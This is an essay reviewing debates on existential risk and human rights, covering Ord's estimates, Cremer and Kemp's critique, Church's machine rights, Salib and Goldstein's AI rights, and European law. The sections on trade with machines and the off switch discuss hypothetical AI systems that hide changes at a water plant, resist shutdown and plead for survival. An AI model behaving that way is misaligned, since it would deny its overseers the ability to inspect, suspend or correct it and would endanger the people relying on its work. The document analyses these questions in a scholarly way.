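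The tournament also ended just before the release of ChatGPT. Its experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and its superforecasters expected this in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. These misses are a reason not to treat the superforecasters' extinction estimate as a sober correction to Ord's, though they don't show that the extinction forecasts were too low, since a capable system isn't necessarily deadly.

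### Whose idea of catastrophe?

The best-known critique of this way of studying risk came from inside the field. *Democratising Risk* (2024) revises a paper that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp circulated in 2021, when Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They think the study of extinction is worthwhile and overdue, but they criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they find in the work of both Bostrom and Ord.

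The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism values the chance for people to become more than human. Total utilitarianism holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermism gives priority, at least in some decisions, to effects on the distant future. Because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would fall into the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

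Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would accept this, although their evidence is indirect. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. In another, 90 per cent of the members of a transhumanist association who replied were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be right, but they object to relying on it alone when the choices affect everybody.

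Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. He wants people to make the world safe first and decide what to do with the future later, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. Some people would see a permanent halt to certain kinds of research as safety, while a transhumanist would see it as a ruined future. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, so the disagreement is mainly about futures in which people survive.

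Their solution is to divide the subject into four fields. Two would be largely scientific, one studying what causes global catastrophes and the other what could cause human extinction. The other two would be largely philosophical. Extinction ethics would examine whether and why extinction would be bad, and existential ethics would examine what kinds of society are good or bad, now and in the far future.

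Suppose an AI system took permanent control of government but kept everyone healthy and comfortable. This could be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Someone studying extinction would not count it as extinction, because nobody had died. Scholars of existential ethics would ask how bad the outcome was, and a human rights lawyer would ask whether people could still vote their rulers out.

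The division would let people who disagree about ethics use the same risk estimates. One person may think extinction would be terrible because it would prevent countless future lives, while the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks causing it would be wrong because of the suffering involved. Both can use the same estimate of how likely a virus is to kill everyone. The division would also prevent a common mistake by journalists, who have reported Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction. The division cannot keep values out altogether, because someone still has to decide which dangers to study and what to give up to prevent them. Cremer and Kemp accept this and ask researchers to state their moral assumptions.

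### Multiplying by guesses

Cremer and Kemp also criticise the use of expected value when nobody knows the probabilities. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment they describe, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if the promised benefit is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Multiplying a tiny reduction in risk by trillions of future lives raises the same problem. Ord's estimate for AI is far too high to count as this kind of gamble, but this answers the criticism only if the estimate can be trusted.

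*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that high estimates can also undermine the argument from future lives. In a simple case where the risk stays at 1 in 6 every century, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from this century adds only one more. The gain is enormous only if the danger falls sharply after the present period. Ord expects the dangerous period to last only a handful of centuries, but that is a further prediction. None of this weakens the case for protecting people alive today, who would face a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe whether or not the risk falls later.

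Ranking introduces another bias. If ten dangers were equally likely and an analyst estimated some too high and others too low, the one at the top of the list would be one the analyst had overestimated. The bias grows with the size of the errors, so a first-place ranking for the most speculative danger, as AI had on Ord's 2020 list, is a reason for suspicion. But AI could also have come first because it is the most dangerous.

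### Who chooses the remedy?

Most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires supply much of their funding. Cremer and Kemp think this group has too much influence over decisions that affect everyone, and they fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers.

Cremer and Kemp point to Bostrom's 2019 paper on technologies that could let a few people devastate civilisation. It describes a possible defence in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that officials monitor. Kurzweil's proposals in 2000 had already relied on police surveillance, but this system would cover every person on Earth. Cremer and Kemp argue that the armies, technology companies and powerful states that create many of the dangers would often control the surveillance too. They also cite a study of natural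 disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The finding is suggestive, but it comes from storms and earthquakes rather than engineered viruses.

Cremer and Kemp would reconsider an option close to Joy's relinquishment. They ask why researchers so rarely discuss stopping dangerous technologies if new technologies cause nearly all the risk. As a precedent, they cite a 1970s treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research. Ord has argued that ending all technological progress would guarantee our destruction by natural risks. On his own figures, however, the chance of a natural catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per century, so the average wait for one would be about a million years, which is plenty of time to develop an asteroid defence without developing every other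 technology.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to review proposals for reducing risk. An assembly is well placed to decide whether freedom tags are worse than the danger they are meant to prevent, but it may not be better at estimating that danger. Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work suggesting that diverse groups solve problems more accurately, but in the 2022 tournament months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

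### One eruption, three worlds

Another criticism concerns the form of a list like Ord's. In Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, three legal scholars argue that research on existential risk concentrates on hazards, meaning the external events that could kill us. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to succumb to a hazard, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and building them on a fault line creates exposure. Even a strong earthquake kills nobody in an empty desert, because no people or houses are exposed to it.

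The effect of a huge volcanic eruption would depend on all three. If ash and gas blocked so much sunlight that for two years the world harvested only 40 per cent of the food it needed, the harvests would supply 9.6 months' worth of food.

In the first world, governments hold three months of food in reserve and have no other plan. They have 12.6 months of food in total for a 24-month shortage, enough to keep just over half the population alive if they share it perfectly. In the second, governments hold eight months of food in reserve and have prepared other food sources that add seven more. They have 24.6 months of food in total, enough for everyone. In the third, governments hold the same small reserves as in the first, but more crops grow in regions that stay warm, so the harvest falls only to 70 per cent of what people need. They have 19.8 months of food in total, enough for more than four-fifths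 of the population. The volcano is the same in all three worlds, but compared with the first, the second is less vulnerable and the third is less exposed.

Even the first world is far from extinction. Liu and colleagues worry that a shock can set off further failures, as when hungry states fight over grain and the fighting cuts off fuel and medicine. They call such slow, tangled collapses "boring apocalypses". They give examples that make a cascade like this plausible, but do not estimate how likely it is to kill everyone.

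They sort many vulnerabilities into categories familiar to lawyers. The world's failure to deploy an asteroid defence is an omission. Its dependence on a few uniform crops, which one disease could destroy, resembles negligence. Some states create an intentional vulnerability by keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, accepting a greater chance of accidental war for the sake of deterrence. These categories bring threat models closer to human rights because they direct attention to people who could have acted differently. After a volcanic eruption, for example, a government may be accountable for having sold its emergency grain.

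Reducing exposure also means giving up things people value. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans and encouraged residents to return, although it knew the city would remain unsafe. People had reasons of culture, history and identity to live there. Liu and colleagues do not blame them, but observe that societies often do not choose the safest course.

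### Are rough numbers better than none?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use such forecasts, but accepts that concrete evidence might arrive too late to help. Waiting for deaths to accumulate would not solve the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that a trend based on deaths from today's AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the systems people fear. The absence of past extinctions is equally uninformative, because AI could cause human extinction only once.

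Defenders of rough estimates can also point out that governments set priorities whether or not anyone writes down a probability. An official who spends nothing on a danger has treated it as negligible. Words such as "unlikely" can hide disagreement, because one reader may take them to mean 1 in 5 and another 1 in 10,000. Aird values Ord's table partly because it helps readers find where they disagree with Ord. Someone who accepts a 50 per cent chance of superhuman AI but only a 2 per cent chance of then losing control gets an overall risk of 1 per cent, and can argue with Ord about the second step.

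These are good reasons to publish estimates, but they do not make the estimates fit for every decision. Better ventilation and faster vaccines are probably worth having whether the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000, especially since they also help against ordinary disease. But a government proposing permanent surveillance of the whole population would need much better evidence than an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

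### Which criticisms apply to every threat model?

Unprecedented technologies have no track record, which is a problem for any threat model of them, whatever the modeler's moral views. It weakens estimates of how likely the harm is more than accounts of how it would happen. For instance, engineers can test whether a virus survives in the air without knowing how likely anyone is to release it. The criticism applies much less to asteroids, because astronomers can count them.

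The objection to techno-utopian values applies to definitions of existential risk that count a lost future as a catastrophe. People can model the threat of a pandemic that kills everyone, or ten million people, without believing in transhumanism. They still have to choose which harms matter, as do people who write lists of human rights.

Liu and colleagues' criticism applies to threat models that cover only the hazard. A threat model can also include food reserves and hospitals in its pathway, and Ord already accounts for some such interactions. He treats war between great powers as a "risk factor" that adds more than a percentage point to total existential risk, much of it by making other dangers worse. His table omits it, although by his estimates it contributes more than all the natural risks combined.

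Cremer and Kemp's warning about emergency powers concerns how people act on a threat model. A virus is just as contagious if a small, wealthy group was the first to study it, and the group's estimate of the danger may be right even if its remedy is intolerable. But every remedy can do harm, so an analysis is incomplete if it considers only how to reduce the original danger.

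## George Church's case for generalising human rights

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who helped develop the tools for reading and editing DNA, doubts that humanity is the right group to protect. In *The Rights of Machines*, Church (2019) argued that people should worry less about a conflict with robots and more about "the rights of all sentients". The essay is a chapter of Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection in which the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn warned that AI would likely kill everyone. Medium also published the essay as *A Bill of Rights for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

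Church begins with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who warned in 1950 that machines able to learn might make decisions people would not accept. Church complains that nearly seventy years later nobody had even stated the problem well. He wants a new approach that generalises "human" rights and "our existential needs". He uses the second phrase only once and does not define it, though he does remark that the ultimate value is the survival of genes and memes (ideas that pass from mind to mind). That is not quite the same as the survival of people, since memes would survive if machines carried on human culture after every holder of human rights had died.

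Church also cautions that a technologist who writes "should" may be giving a warning or a detached assessment rather than stating a preference. Much of the essay consists of questions, and it is less of a draft law than its title on Medium suggests.

### Three familiar fears

According to Church, concern has tended to focus on "us versus them" for robots, grey goo for nanotechnology and "monocultures of clones" for biology. A monoculture is a population of genetically identical organisms, such as a field planted with a single variety of crop, and its usual weakness is that one disease can destroy all of it. Joy's warning covered the same three technologies, but his biological fear was an engineered plague. Engineered pathogens appear in Church's essay only as a detail in a thought experiment, in which a terrorist is carrying some. This is a large omission, since Ord rated engineered pandemics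 far above any natural danger. Church later joined a warning against mirror bacteria, so he evidently does not think engineered organisms are harmless.

Church mentions films from *Colossus* in 1970 to *Ex Machina* in 2015, but says little about why people settled on these fears. He asks what would follow if people could make or grow almost anything, as safely as they liked, and any thinking being could use any technology. On that assumption, grey goo and vulnerable clones would be design faults that engineers can correct. Humans and robots would also no longer be separate sides, because Church expects mixtures of human, animal and machine. The remaining problem would be how very different minds treat one another.

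But engineers who can make a technology safe can choose not to, and giving any thinking being access to any technology is close to what frightened Joy.

Church's better argument against relying on bans is that they give way once the benefits seem to outweigh the risks, even if only slightly and for a short time. Before Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in-vitro fertilisation, was born in 1978, many people feared that she would be deformed. Few would object to the procedure on those grounds now. Church expects healthy people to use treatments for cognitive decline to sharpen their minds. He also notes that laboratories can already grow "brain organoids", pieces of brain tissue that might one day reach the size of a human brain. If new kinds of mind will arrive whether or not the law allows them, people need to decide how to treat them.

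This is a problem with Joy's case for relinquishment, though the example favours Church. People came to accept in-vitro fertilisation because the babies were healthy, but experience with a deadlier smallpox would make them less accepting of the technology behind it.

### Supervolcanoes and asteroids

Church wants people to use the new diversity of minds against global existential risks such as supervolcanoes and asteroids. These examples suit his purpose because an asteroid threatens both people and machines. He does not explain how the new minds would help. In an earlier answer for Edge, the online salon that Brockman founded, Church hoped that hybrids of brain and computer might plan over thousands of years. He also suggested that these hybrids might be safer than purely silicon minds, which have no evolutionary history, or than unaided people, who still have their old biases.

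These priorities are strange given Ord's figures. Even if the new minds removed both dangers, humanity would be worse off if creating them added more than about 1 in 9,900 to existential risk, and Ord's estimate for unaligned AI is nearly a thousand times that. His estimate is a guess, and minds that could stop a volcano might also prevent pandemics or wars, but the gap is very wide. Astronomers have also found most of the large asteroids without help from new minds.

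### Whom the rights would cover

Church puts "human" in quotation marks because he doubts the word has ever described a group with equal rights. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, he did not include women or people of colour. Children, patients and prisoners still have different rights from other people. Church also cites a case about two chimpanzees kept for research in New York. An appeal court refused to treat chimpanzees as legal persons because they have no duties or responsibilities in society, and critics replied that the same reasoning would exclude small children. Church asks what prevents people from extending rights to other animals, organoids, machines and hybrids.

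A similar proposal, OpenGlobalRights' *From Human rights to sentient rights*, defines sentience as the capacity for subjective experience. Church is less strict. He argues that nobody can check whether a baby or a coma patient has the same inner life as the rest of us, and asks why a being that convincingly claims to feel pain should have to prove more. But a baby also has a brain like ours, whereas a program trained on human writing can imitate claims of pain. Church expects computers to make "spectacularly compelling pleas for survival" and people to have great difficulty switching them off. A test based on convincing claims would therefore favour the machines best at manipulating people.

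Mistakes about sentience can lead to human deaths. In *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19* (2019), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a rescuer who can save either five people or six robots that might be conscious. Equal rights require saving the robots, but if they are not conscious, five people have died for nothing. The rescuer could instead weight each robot by the chance that it is conscious, and save the robots only if that chance is above five in six. This seems more sensible, but it gives up equal rights for every being whose sentience is in doubt, which for now would mean every machine.

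Certainty would bring a different problem, because machines might vastly outnumber people. Church speculates that a biological computer could eventually copy itself about as fast as cells divide, which takes between eleven minutes and a day. If one mind doubled daily, there would be 8.6 billion after 33 days, more than the number of people on Earth. BioEdge (2026) describes a bill of rights that would give all sentient entities a right to life and the freedom to reproduce, including by making "mind clones". In his answer for Edge, Church asked whether a copy of his own brain should have a vote, and suggested that it might first have to show that it differed from existing individuals. This requirement would not limit the numbers for long, since he also noted that copies begin to diverge immediately. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* considers where such reasoning leads. It argues that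 if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity should fall far down the list of priorities, and leaves readers to decide whether to accept that or reject the principles.

### A city's water supply

A right to life for all sentient beings protects people from machines in one sense, because it gives every machine able to understand the rule a duty not to kill. Such machines join states and companies as duty-bearers. Church would also apply reward, punishment and restriction to any machine whose behaviour people want to manage. But the right also protects sentient machines, and protecting them can conflict with protecting people.

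Suppose a machine that may well be sentient runs the water supply for a million people. Its engineers find that it has been hiding changes to the treatment process, and they cannot tell why. The state must protect the residents' right to life, so the engineers need to read the machine's memory and perhaps switch it off. But the machine claims privacy and a right to life of its own, and the engineers cannot satisfy both sides. Wright points out in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)* that giving a right to one holder takes options away from governments and third parties. In this case, the engineers might lose the option of switching the machine off.

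Church writes that people dealing with alien minds will have to make their ethics explicit, "even algorithmic", but he gives no rule for ranking these claims. He criticises Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which would settle the matter in the residents' favour, for placing a robot's survival below human safety and human orders. He also asks whether machines could fairly demand to read and change our minds if we do the same to theirs. The comparison is weak here. The engineers want to inspect the machine because a million people depend on its work, and a human manager who hid changes to the treatment process would also have to hand over the records. Altering the machine's mind is harder to justify, since nobody may rewrite the manager's personality.

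Church is more helpful in explaining how the conflict arose. He remarks that in the trolley problem, where someone must choose whom a runaway tram will kill, the real ethical decision came years earlier, when pedestrians gained access to the rails. Likewise, if the city kept no staff who could run the plant by hand, its worst decision was to hand the water supply over to the machine, because the engineers could then not stop the machine to investigate without risking cutting off the water.

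### Trade with machines

Church's main reason for machine rights is fair treatment. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, base their case for such rights on a threat model. They expect companies to build systems that can carry out long-term plans, some with goals that people do not share. The argument does not depend on whether these systems are conscious. People will want to switch off a system that uses resources on things they do not value, and the system will resist because it cannot reach its goals once it is off. Each side then has a reason to strike first.

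Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the illustration below, the numbers are invented, higher is better, and the human result comes first.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI is peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by leaving it alone. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if neither attacked.

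Threatening to punish the AI makes little difference, because it already expects people to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be switched off is also unreliable, because people would still gain by breaking the promise and the AI therefore has no reason to believe it. Salib and Goldstein find that even a believable promise would resolve only some versions of the dilemma. They recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI could then trade a cancer cure for computing power. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since a breach would leave nobody to sue, but courts can enforce ordinary bargains, and the gains from these accumulate.

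Suppose future trade is worth 4 to each side and an attack would end it. Peace now gives each side 7, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives the attacker 5. Neither side wants to strike first if it expects peace, but a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting than by doing nothing. Trade therefore reduces the need for trust without removing it. If trade is worth only 1, peace gives each side 4 and the original dilemma returns.

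The argument therefore depends on how much people can offer. Salib and Goldstein think worthwhile bargains will remain possible for longer than many expect, partly because people may stay better at some valuable tasks. Economists would add that even a machine that was better at everything could gain by leaving people the work where its lead was smallest. But it might gain more by taking the land and electricity people use, which is close to what Moravec feared from robot industries. A more capable machine would also have less to lose in a fight. Trade therefore looks like good protection while machines need people, but much poorer protection afterwards.

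Salib and Goldstein do not think rights are the ideal solution. They would prefer the law to delay powerful AI agents until developers can make them reliably safe, but they doubt such a ban would work worldwide.

### The off switch

An obvious objection is that rights for AI could weaken human control. A system that can own property can buy computers and hire people. Church foresees machines gaining power behind a human figurehead who blindly signs whatever they produce. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark worry more specifically that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system.

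In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) use American law to answer them. They see no difficulty if AI systems have only the status of corporations, because a state can dissolve a corporation it has created. That covers the economic rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. The harder case is a future system that the law recognises as a natural person, like a human being, with a right to go on existing. Alexander and Simon do not think today's language models qualify and do not recommend building systems that would.

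Alexander and Simon base their answer on the difference between an off switch and a kill switch. A kill switch destroys the system, while an off switch suspends it and saves its current state and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that someone can restart it. The law already allows officials to quarantine people, commit them to hospital or detain them before trial to protect the public, provided they follow fair procedures. They argue that suspending an AI belongs with these measures, not with execution, and that regular reviews could be used to decide when it was safe to restart the system. People would keep their own right to protection from AI.

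In the city, the engineers could suspend the machine and run the plant by hand while investigators examined the saved copy. The machine would lose time, but the residents' lives would not depend on its intentions. This is a far better answer than Church's essay provides, though it needs an emergency rule that lets the engineers act first and justify themselves afterwards, because poisoned water could kill people before a court met.

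Suspending a machine also leaves some danger, because someone could steal the saved copy and restart it. Alexander and Simon concede that rights might make permanent deletion harder to justify, but they think an off switch would be enough in almost every relevant scenario. If investigators never declared the machine safe, its suspension might last forever, which for the machine would differ little from deletion.

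Alexander and Simon add that rights could make machines easier to control. Police would rather bring in a cooperative suspect than clear a minefield, although only the suspect has rights. Likewise, a machine that expects fair treatment may accept suspension, while one that expects deletion has good reason to resist. But the machine would have to believe that people would restart it, and Salib and Goldstein think it would not trust such a promise. Alexander and Simon suggest that, when its existence is at stake, perhaps only a firm right to exist would secure its cooperation, though nobody has yet tested this with a machine that had such a right.

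Their legal argument is a convincing reply to the claim that rights must forbid an off switch, but less so to the worry that people would hesitate to use one. A machine with rights could have a lawyer help it make Church's "compelling pleas" to a judge, and if the machine was dangerous, each delay would leave the public exposed.

The conflict would not arise if nobody built such machines. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, quoted in *Does conscious AI deserve rights?* (2020), recommends working out what would make an AI need rights and then not building it. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza also advise against designing AI whose moral status is unclear. Even Alexander and Simon describe their scheme as a plan B in case a ban fails. Church would probably reply that this line will move like the others. But it is hard to see what sentience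 would add at a water plant, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett writes in his own chapter of Brockman's collection that "we need intelligent tools."

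## Human rights aimed at AI: proposals and European law

George Church wanted to extend rights to machines. In *From responsible robotics towards a human rights regime*, the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu and the robotics researcher Karolina Zawieska instead propose human rights that people could assert against the harms machines cause. Liu and Zawieska think human rights law misses much of this harm because it developed to restrain governments. Liu, who works in Copenhagen, also co-wrote the paper on boring apocalypses.

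Part of the problem is what existing rights cover. People have usually won a right after some wrong showed why they needed it, and the worst wrongs tended to come from states. Freedom of speech stops a government from banning a newspaper, but does little for a writer whose articles nobody sees because a ranking program puts them at the bottom of every page. If rights appear only after wrongs, rights against machines will also come only after machines have wronged people.

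Victims also face two obstacles in holding a company that uses AI to account. Human rights duties fall mainly on states, not companies, and the decision came from a machine.

Human rights law also focuses on harm that one act directly causes to one victim. Suppose twenty landlords score tenants with the same program, which marks down anyone who has moved often. A woman who has moved repeatedly to escape a violent husband applies to all twenty, and each turns her away, as a landlord is normally free to do. Together the refusals leave her with nowhere to live, but a court might not find that any one of them violated her rights.

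These gaps matter more because sometimes no one is held responsible for what a machine does. People are usually held responsible only for what they could control and foresee, and a system that learns may do things that neither its designer nor its user expected. A court may find nobody to blame, or blame the nearest human for the failure of a whole system. Liu and Zawieska want rights that apply whatever caused the harm. Some of these rights would protect people from interference, and others would strengthen people against the challenges of AI.

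Liu and Zawieska see these rights as an extra layer of safety and borrow a model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up, so another slice helps even if it has holes. This is a good reason to have more than one kind of protection, but it does not settle who would bear the duties. A machine that has injured someone cannot compensate her, so a court would still have to give orders to its owner or to the state. Human rights law has solved similar problems without new rights, as when lawyers came to hold governments responsible for ignoring domestic violence. That approach could help hold companies responsible, but it would not help much against twenty landlords who had each done nothing unlawful. Liu and Zawieska leave open how to build the regime they want.

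### The right not to be measured, analysed or coached

The Council of Europe took up similar questions in 2017. It has 46 member states, is separate from the European Union (EU), and includes the European Court of Human Rights. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, can make recommendations to governments but cannot bind them. An Assembly committee asked the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, for an expert study. In that study, *Human rights in the robot age*, Van Est and Gerritsen (2017) found that existing human rights were a practical starting point for regulating robots and AI, but they argued for two new ones. The French politician Jean-Yves Le Déaut drew on their work in his report to the Assembly.

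*Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (Le Déaut, 2017) covers what the Council calls NBIC convergence, the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Le Déaut writes that biology is becoming a technology, which creates ambitions to improve human abilities, and that technology is gaining properties people associate with living things, such as self-healing, reproduction and intelligent behaviour.

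Bill Joy had looked at much the same technologies and feared plague and grey goo, but Le Déaut mentions reproduction only briefly. His six main examples are self-driving cars, care robots, electronic coaches, software that sorts people into groups, AI in courts, and augmented reality, which places virtual objects over the physical world. A self-driving car can kill its passengers, but none of the six could plausibly kill everyone. This is partly because Le Déaut goes through privacy, dignity, property, free expression and other familiar rights, and asks how new machines affect each one. This method works well for finding harms to existing rights, but is much less likely to identify a new route to extinction.

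One of the two new rights is the right not to be measured, analysed or coached. Electronic coaches, such as fitness bracelets, record how their users sleep, eat or exercise and advise them how to improve. People may choose to wear one, but an employer could press its staff to do so, and the manufacturer may use the data for its own purposes. Le Déaut also describes an experiment in which Facebook and academics at Cornell University tried, without users' consent, to influence the emotions of almost 700,000 people through their news feeds. Companies that build persuasive software do not follow the ethics codes that psychologists have for experiments on people.

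European data law already restricted some decisions made entirely by machines. Le Déaut points out that this is little help to a customer who pays more because software has classified her as rich, since she will probably never find out.

He thinks privacy has eroded through a series of "mini debates". Each concerned one device or incident, national security or business interests usually won, and hardly anyone discussed the combined effect. For example, when Dutch consumers objected that shops were tracking them through their phones' Wi-Fi, two members of the government told them to switch their phones off. The twenty landlords who share a scoring program raise the same problem. A general right to refuse is a good answer because people could object to being tracked without proving which device had harmed them.

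As worded, however, the right is far too broad, since speed cameras measure drivers, and doctors analyse and coach their patients. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2017) narrowed it in a recommendation with the same title as Le Déaut's report, adopted on 28 April. The Assembly asked for guidelines recognising people's ability to refuse profiling, location tracking, and manipulation or influence by a "coach". Even this narrower right would need exceptions, for instance when the police lawfully follow a suspect. Van Est and Gerritsen suggested that the Council clarify how far the existing right to privacy already covers the new right, so judges might reach much the same result by interpreting the right to privacy.

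### The right to meaningful human contact

The other new right concerns care. Le Déaut accepts that robots can help. The Japanese robot Robear lifts patients out of bed, and several studies of Paro, a soft robotic seal, seem to suggest that it improves elderly people's mood and strengthens their social bonds. The Dutch robot Alice asks people whether they have phoned their families lately. But a care home could also use robots to save on staff, and some residents might then have no regular visitor except a machine. Le Déaut would give robots the routine jobs and leave care that needs emotional or personal involvement to people.

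The Assembly recommended that elderly and disabled people be able to choose contact with a human being over a robot. This is a positive right, because someone has to pay for the human contact, and a government short of carers would find it much harder to honour than a right to be left alone. Cilevičs (2017), who wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion on the report, thought that replacing human contact completely might breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans inhuman and degrading treatment. But a resident whose visits fell from two a day to two a week would have a much weaker claim.

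Le Déaut took the idea of "meaningful" contact from a campaign in which hundreds of scientists and other experts had proposed a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". His report left out military robots and drones, a strange omission from a study of robots and human rights. The legal affairs committee partly corrected this. At its suggestion, the Assembly called on states to refrain from automated procedures that select people for targeted killing on the basis of mass surveillance data. The call covered drones and other combat equipment with AI.

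### Human control as a rule

Another part of the recommendation is relevant to much larger dangers. The Assembly wanted guidelines on the need for every machine, robot and AI system to remain under human control. If a machine is intelligent only because of its software, people must be able to take back any power they have given it. Under this rule, a city that let an AI system run its water plant would keep enough trained staff to run the plant without it.

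The demand comes closer than either of the new rights to addressing the risk of AI takeover, but the Assembly did not explain how to meet the demand. In the scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, the system evades human oversight, and a rule that oversight must continue does not show how to prevent that. The Assembly also did not frame the demand as anyone's right, so a resident could not go to court merely because a machine had become hard to switch off.

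Cilevičs also argued that a human being is always accountable, and the Assembly agreed that the creators, owners and managers of an AI system cannot escape accountability by pointing to the machine's "independent" decision. This rule gives victims someone to hold responsible even when nobody foresaw what the machine would do. It could also produce the scapegoats that worry Liu and Zawieska, unless courts distinguish a manager who ignored a warning from one who happened to be on duty.

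### Rights as limits inside the machine

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, try to turn such demands into something engineers could build. Ondrej Bajgar worked at Oxford, partly at the institute where Carla Zoe Cremer had worked, and Jan Horenovsky is a legal scholar in Prague. They expect mistakes in specifying an AI system's goals to do more harm as systems become more capable, possibly enough to pose an existential risk.

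Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of an AI system with the goal of keeping a house clean. It could succeed by killing the inhabitants or by never letting them in. Nobody can write a separate rule against every such shortcut, so they would give all AI systems the same general limits and let the owners choose the goals. The limits would come from negative rights, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. They chose these rights partly because nearly every country already protects them to some extent, often through criminal law. They also thought it made little sense to require every AI system to provide pensions or health care. They believed that even authoritarian governments would not want machines deciding on their own to violate people's rights.

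To make "respecting rights" precise, they define a behaviour as according with human rights if a particular system of courts or commissions would judge that it does. The AI system would predict that judgment before acting. It could learn to do this from past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and from statutes, human feedback and observations of human behaviour.

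Bajgar and Horenovsky tried this informally with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They described a plan to show users links to conspiracy theories, because believers would be easier to predict and would click on more links. GPT-3 answered that the plan violated freedom of thought. They acknowledged that the test was only an illustration, but language models have improved greatly since then. Judging a plan from a written description now looks easier than the other part of the task, which is making sure that the description matches what the system will actually do.

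The AI system would also need a reason to act on its prediction. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest subtracting a penalty for any risk to rights from the reward the system expects for doing its job. Suppose the most it can ever earn is 100 points, and its designers will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it kills someone. The penalty for a death should then be:

100 ÷ (1/10,000) = 1,000,000 points.

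A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone has an expected penalty of 1,000 points, which is more than the system could gain from it. A plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance has an expected penalty of 10 points, and the system might choose it if the alternatives were much worse. The formula Bajgar and Horenovsky printed divides by the probability that the system should respect the right, which appears to be a slip. With a probability of 0.9999, the penalty would be barely over 100 points, and a large enough reward could justify an almost certain death. The formula works if the divisor is the tolerated chance of a violation.

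The cap on the reward also matters because, without it, the system might find a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky would also block any plan above a set level of risk and, when the system is uncertain, have it ask people for help or choose an option known to be safe.

### Does this join rights to existential risk?

It does so more fully than the Assembly's recommendation. Human rights determine what the machine must avoid, and the machine weighs each danger by probability and severity, as someone working on existential risk would. If an AI system planned to release a virus because people were in its way, the rule against killing would apply whether or not its designers cared about distant generations, because extinction caused this way would violate the right to life of everyone alive.

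The combination works less well for very large harms. If the penalty rises in proportion to the number of deaths, the tolerated chance of killing all eight billion people falls to about 1 in 80 trillion, and nobody can estimate a probability that small. If the penalty rises much more slowly, the system treats extinction as only somewhat worse than a car crash. Bajgar and Horenovsky want harm to several people to count for more than harm to one, but they do not say how much more.

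Some existential catastrophes might also involve no rights violation that a court would recognise. In the first of Kaczynski's futures, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, yet they could keep their lives, liberty and property throughout. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that the limits they propose offer little protection against dangers that arise from how society as a whole adapts to AI. They also exclude military systems, and they accept that a world in which AI never violated rights could still fall far short of what the technology might have made possible.

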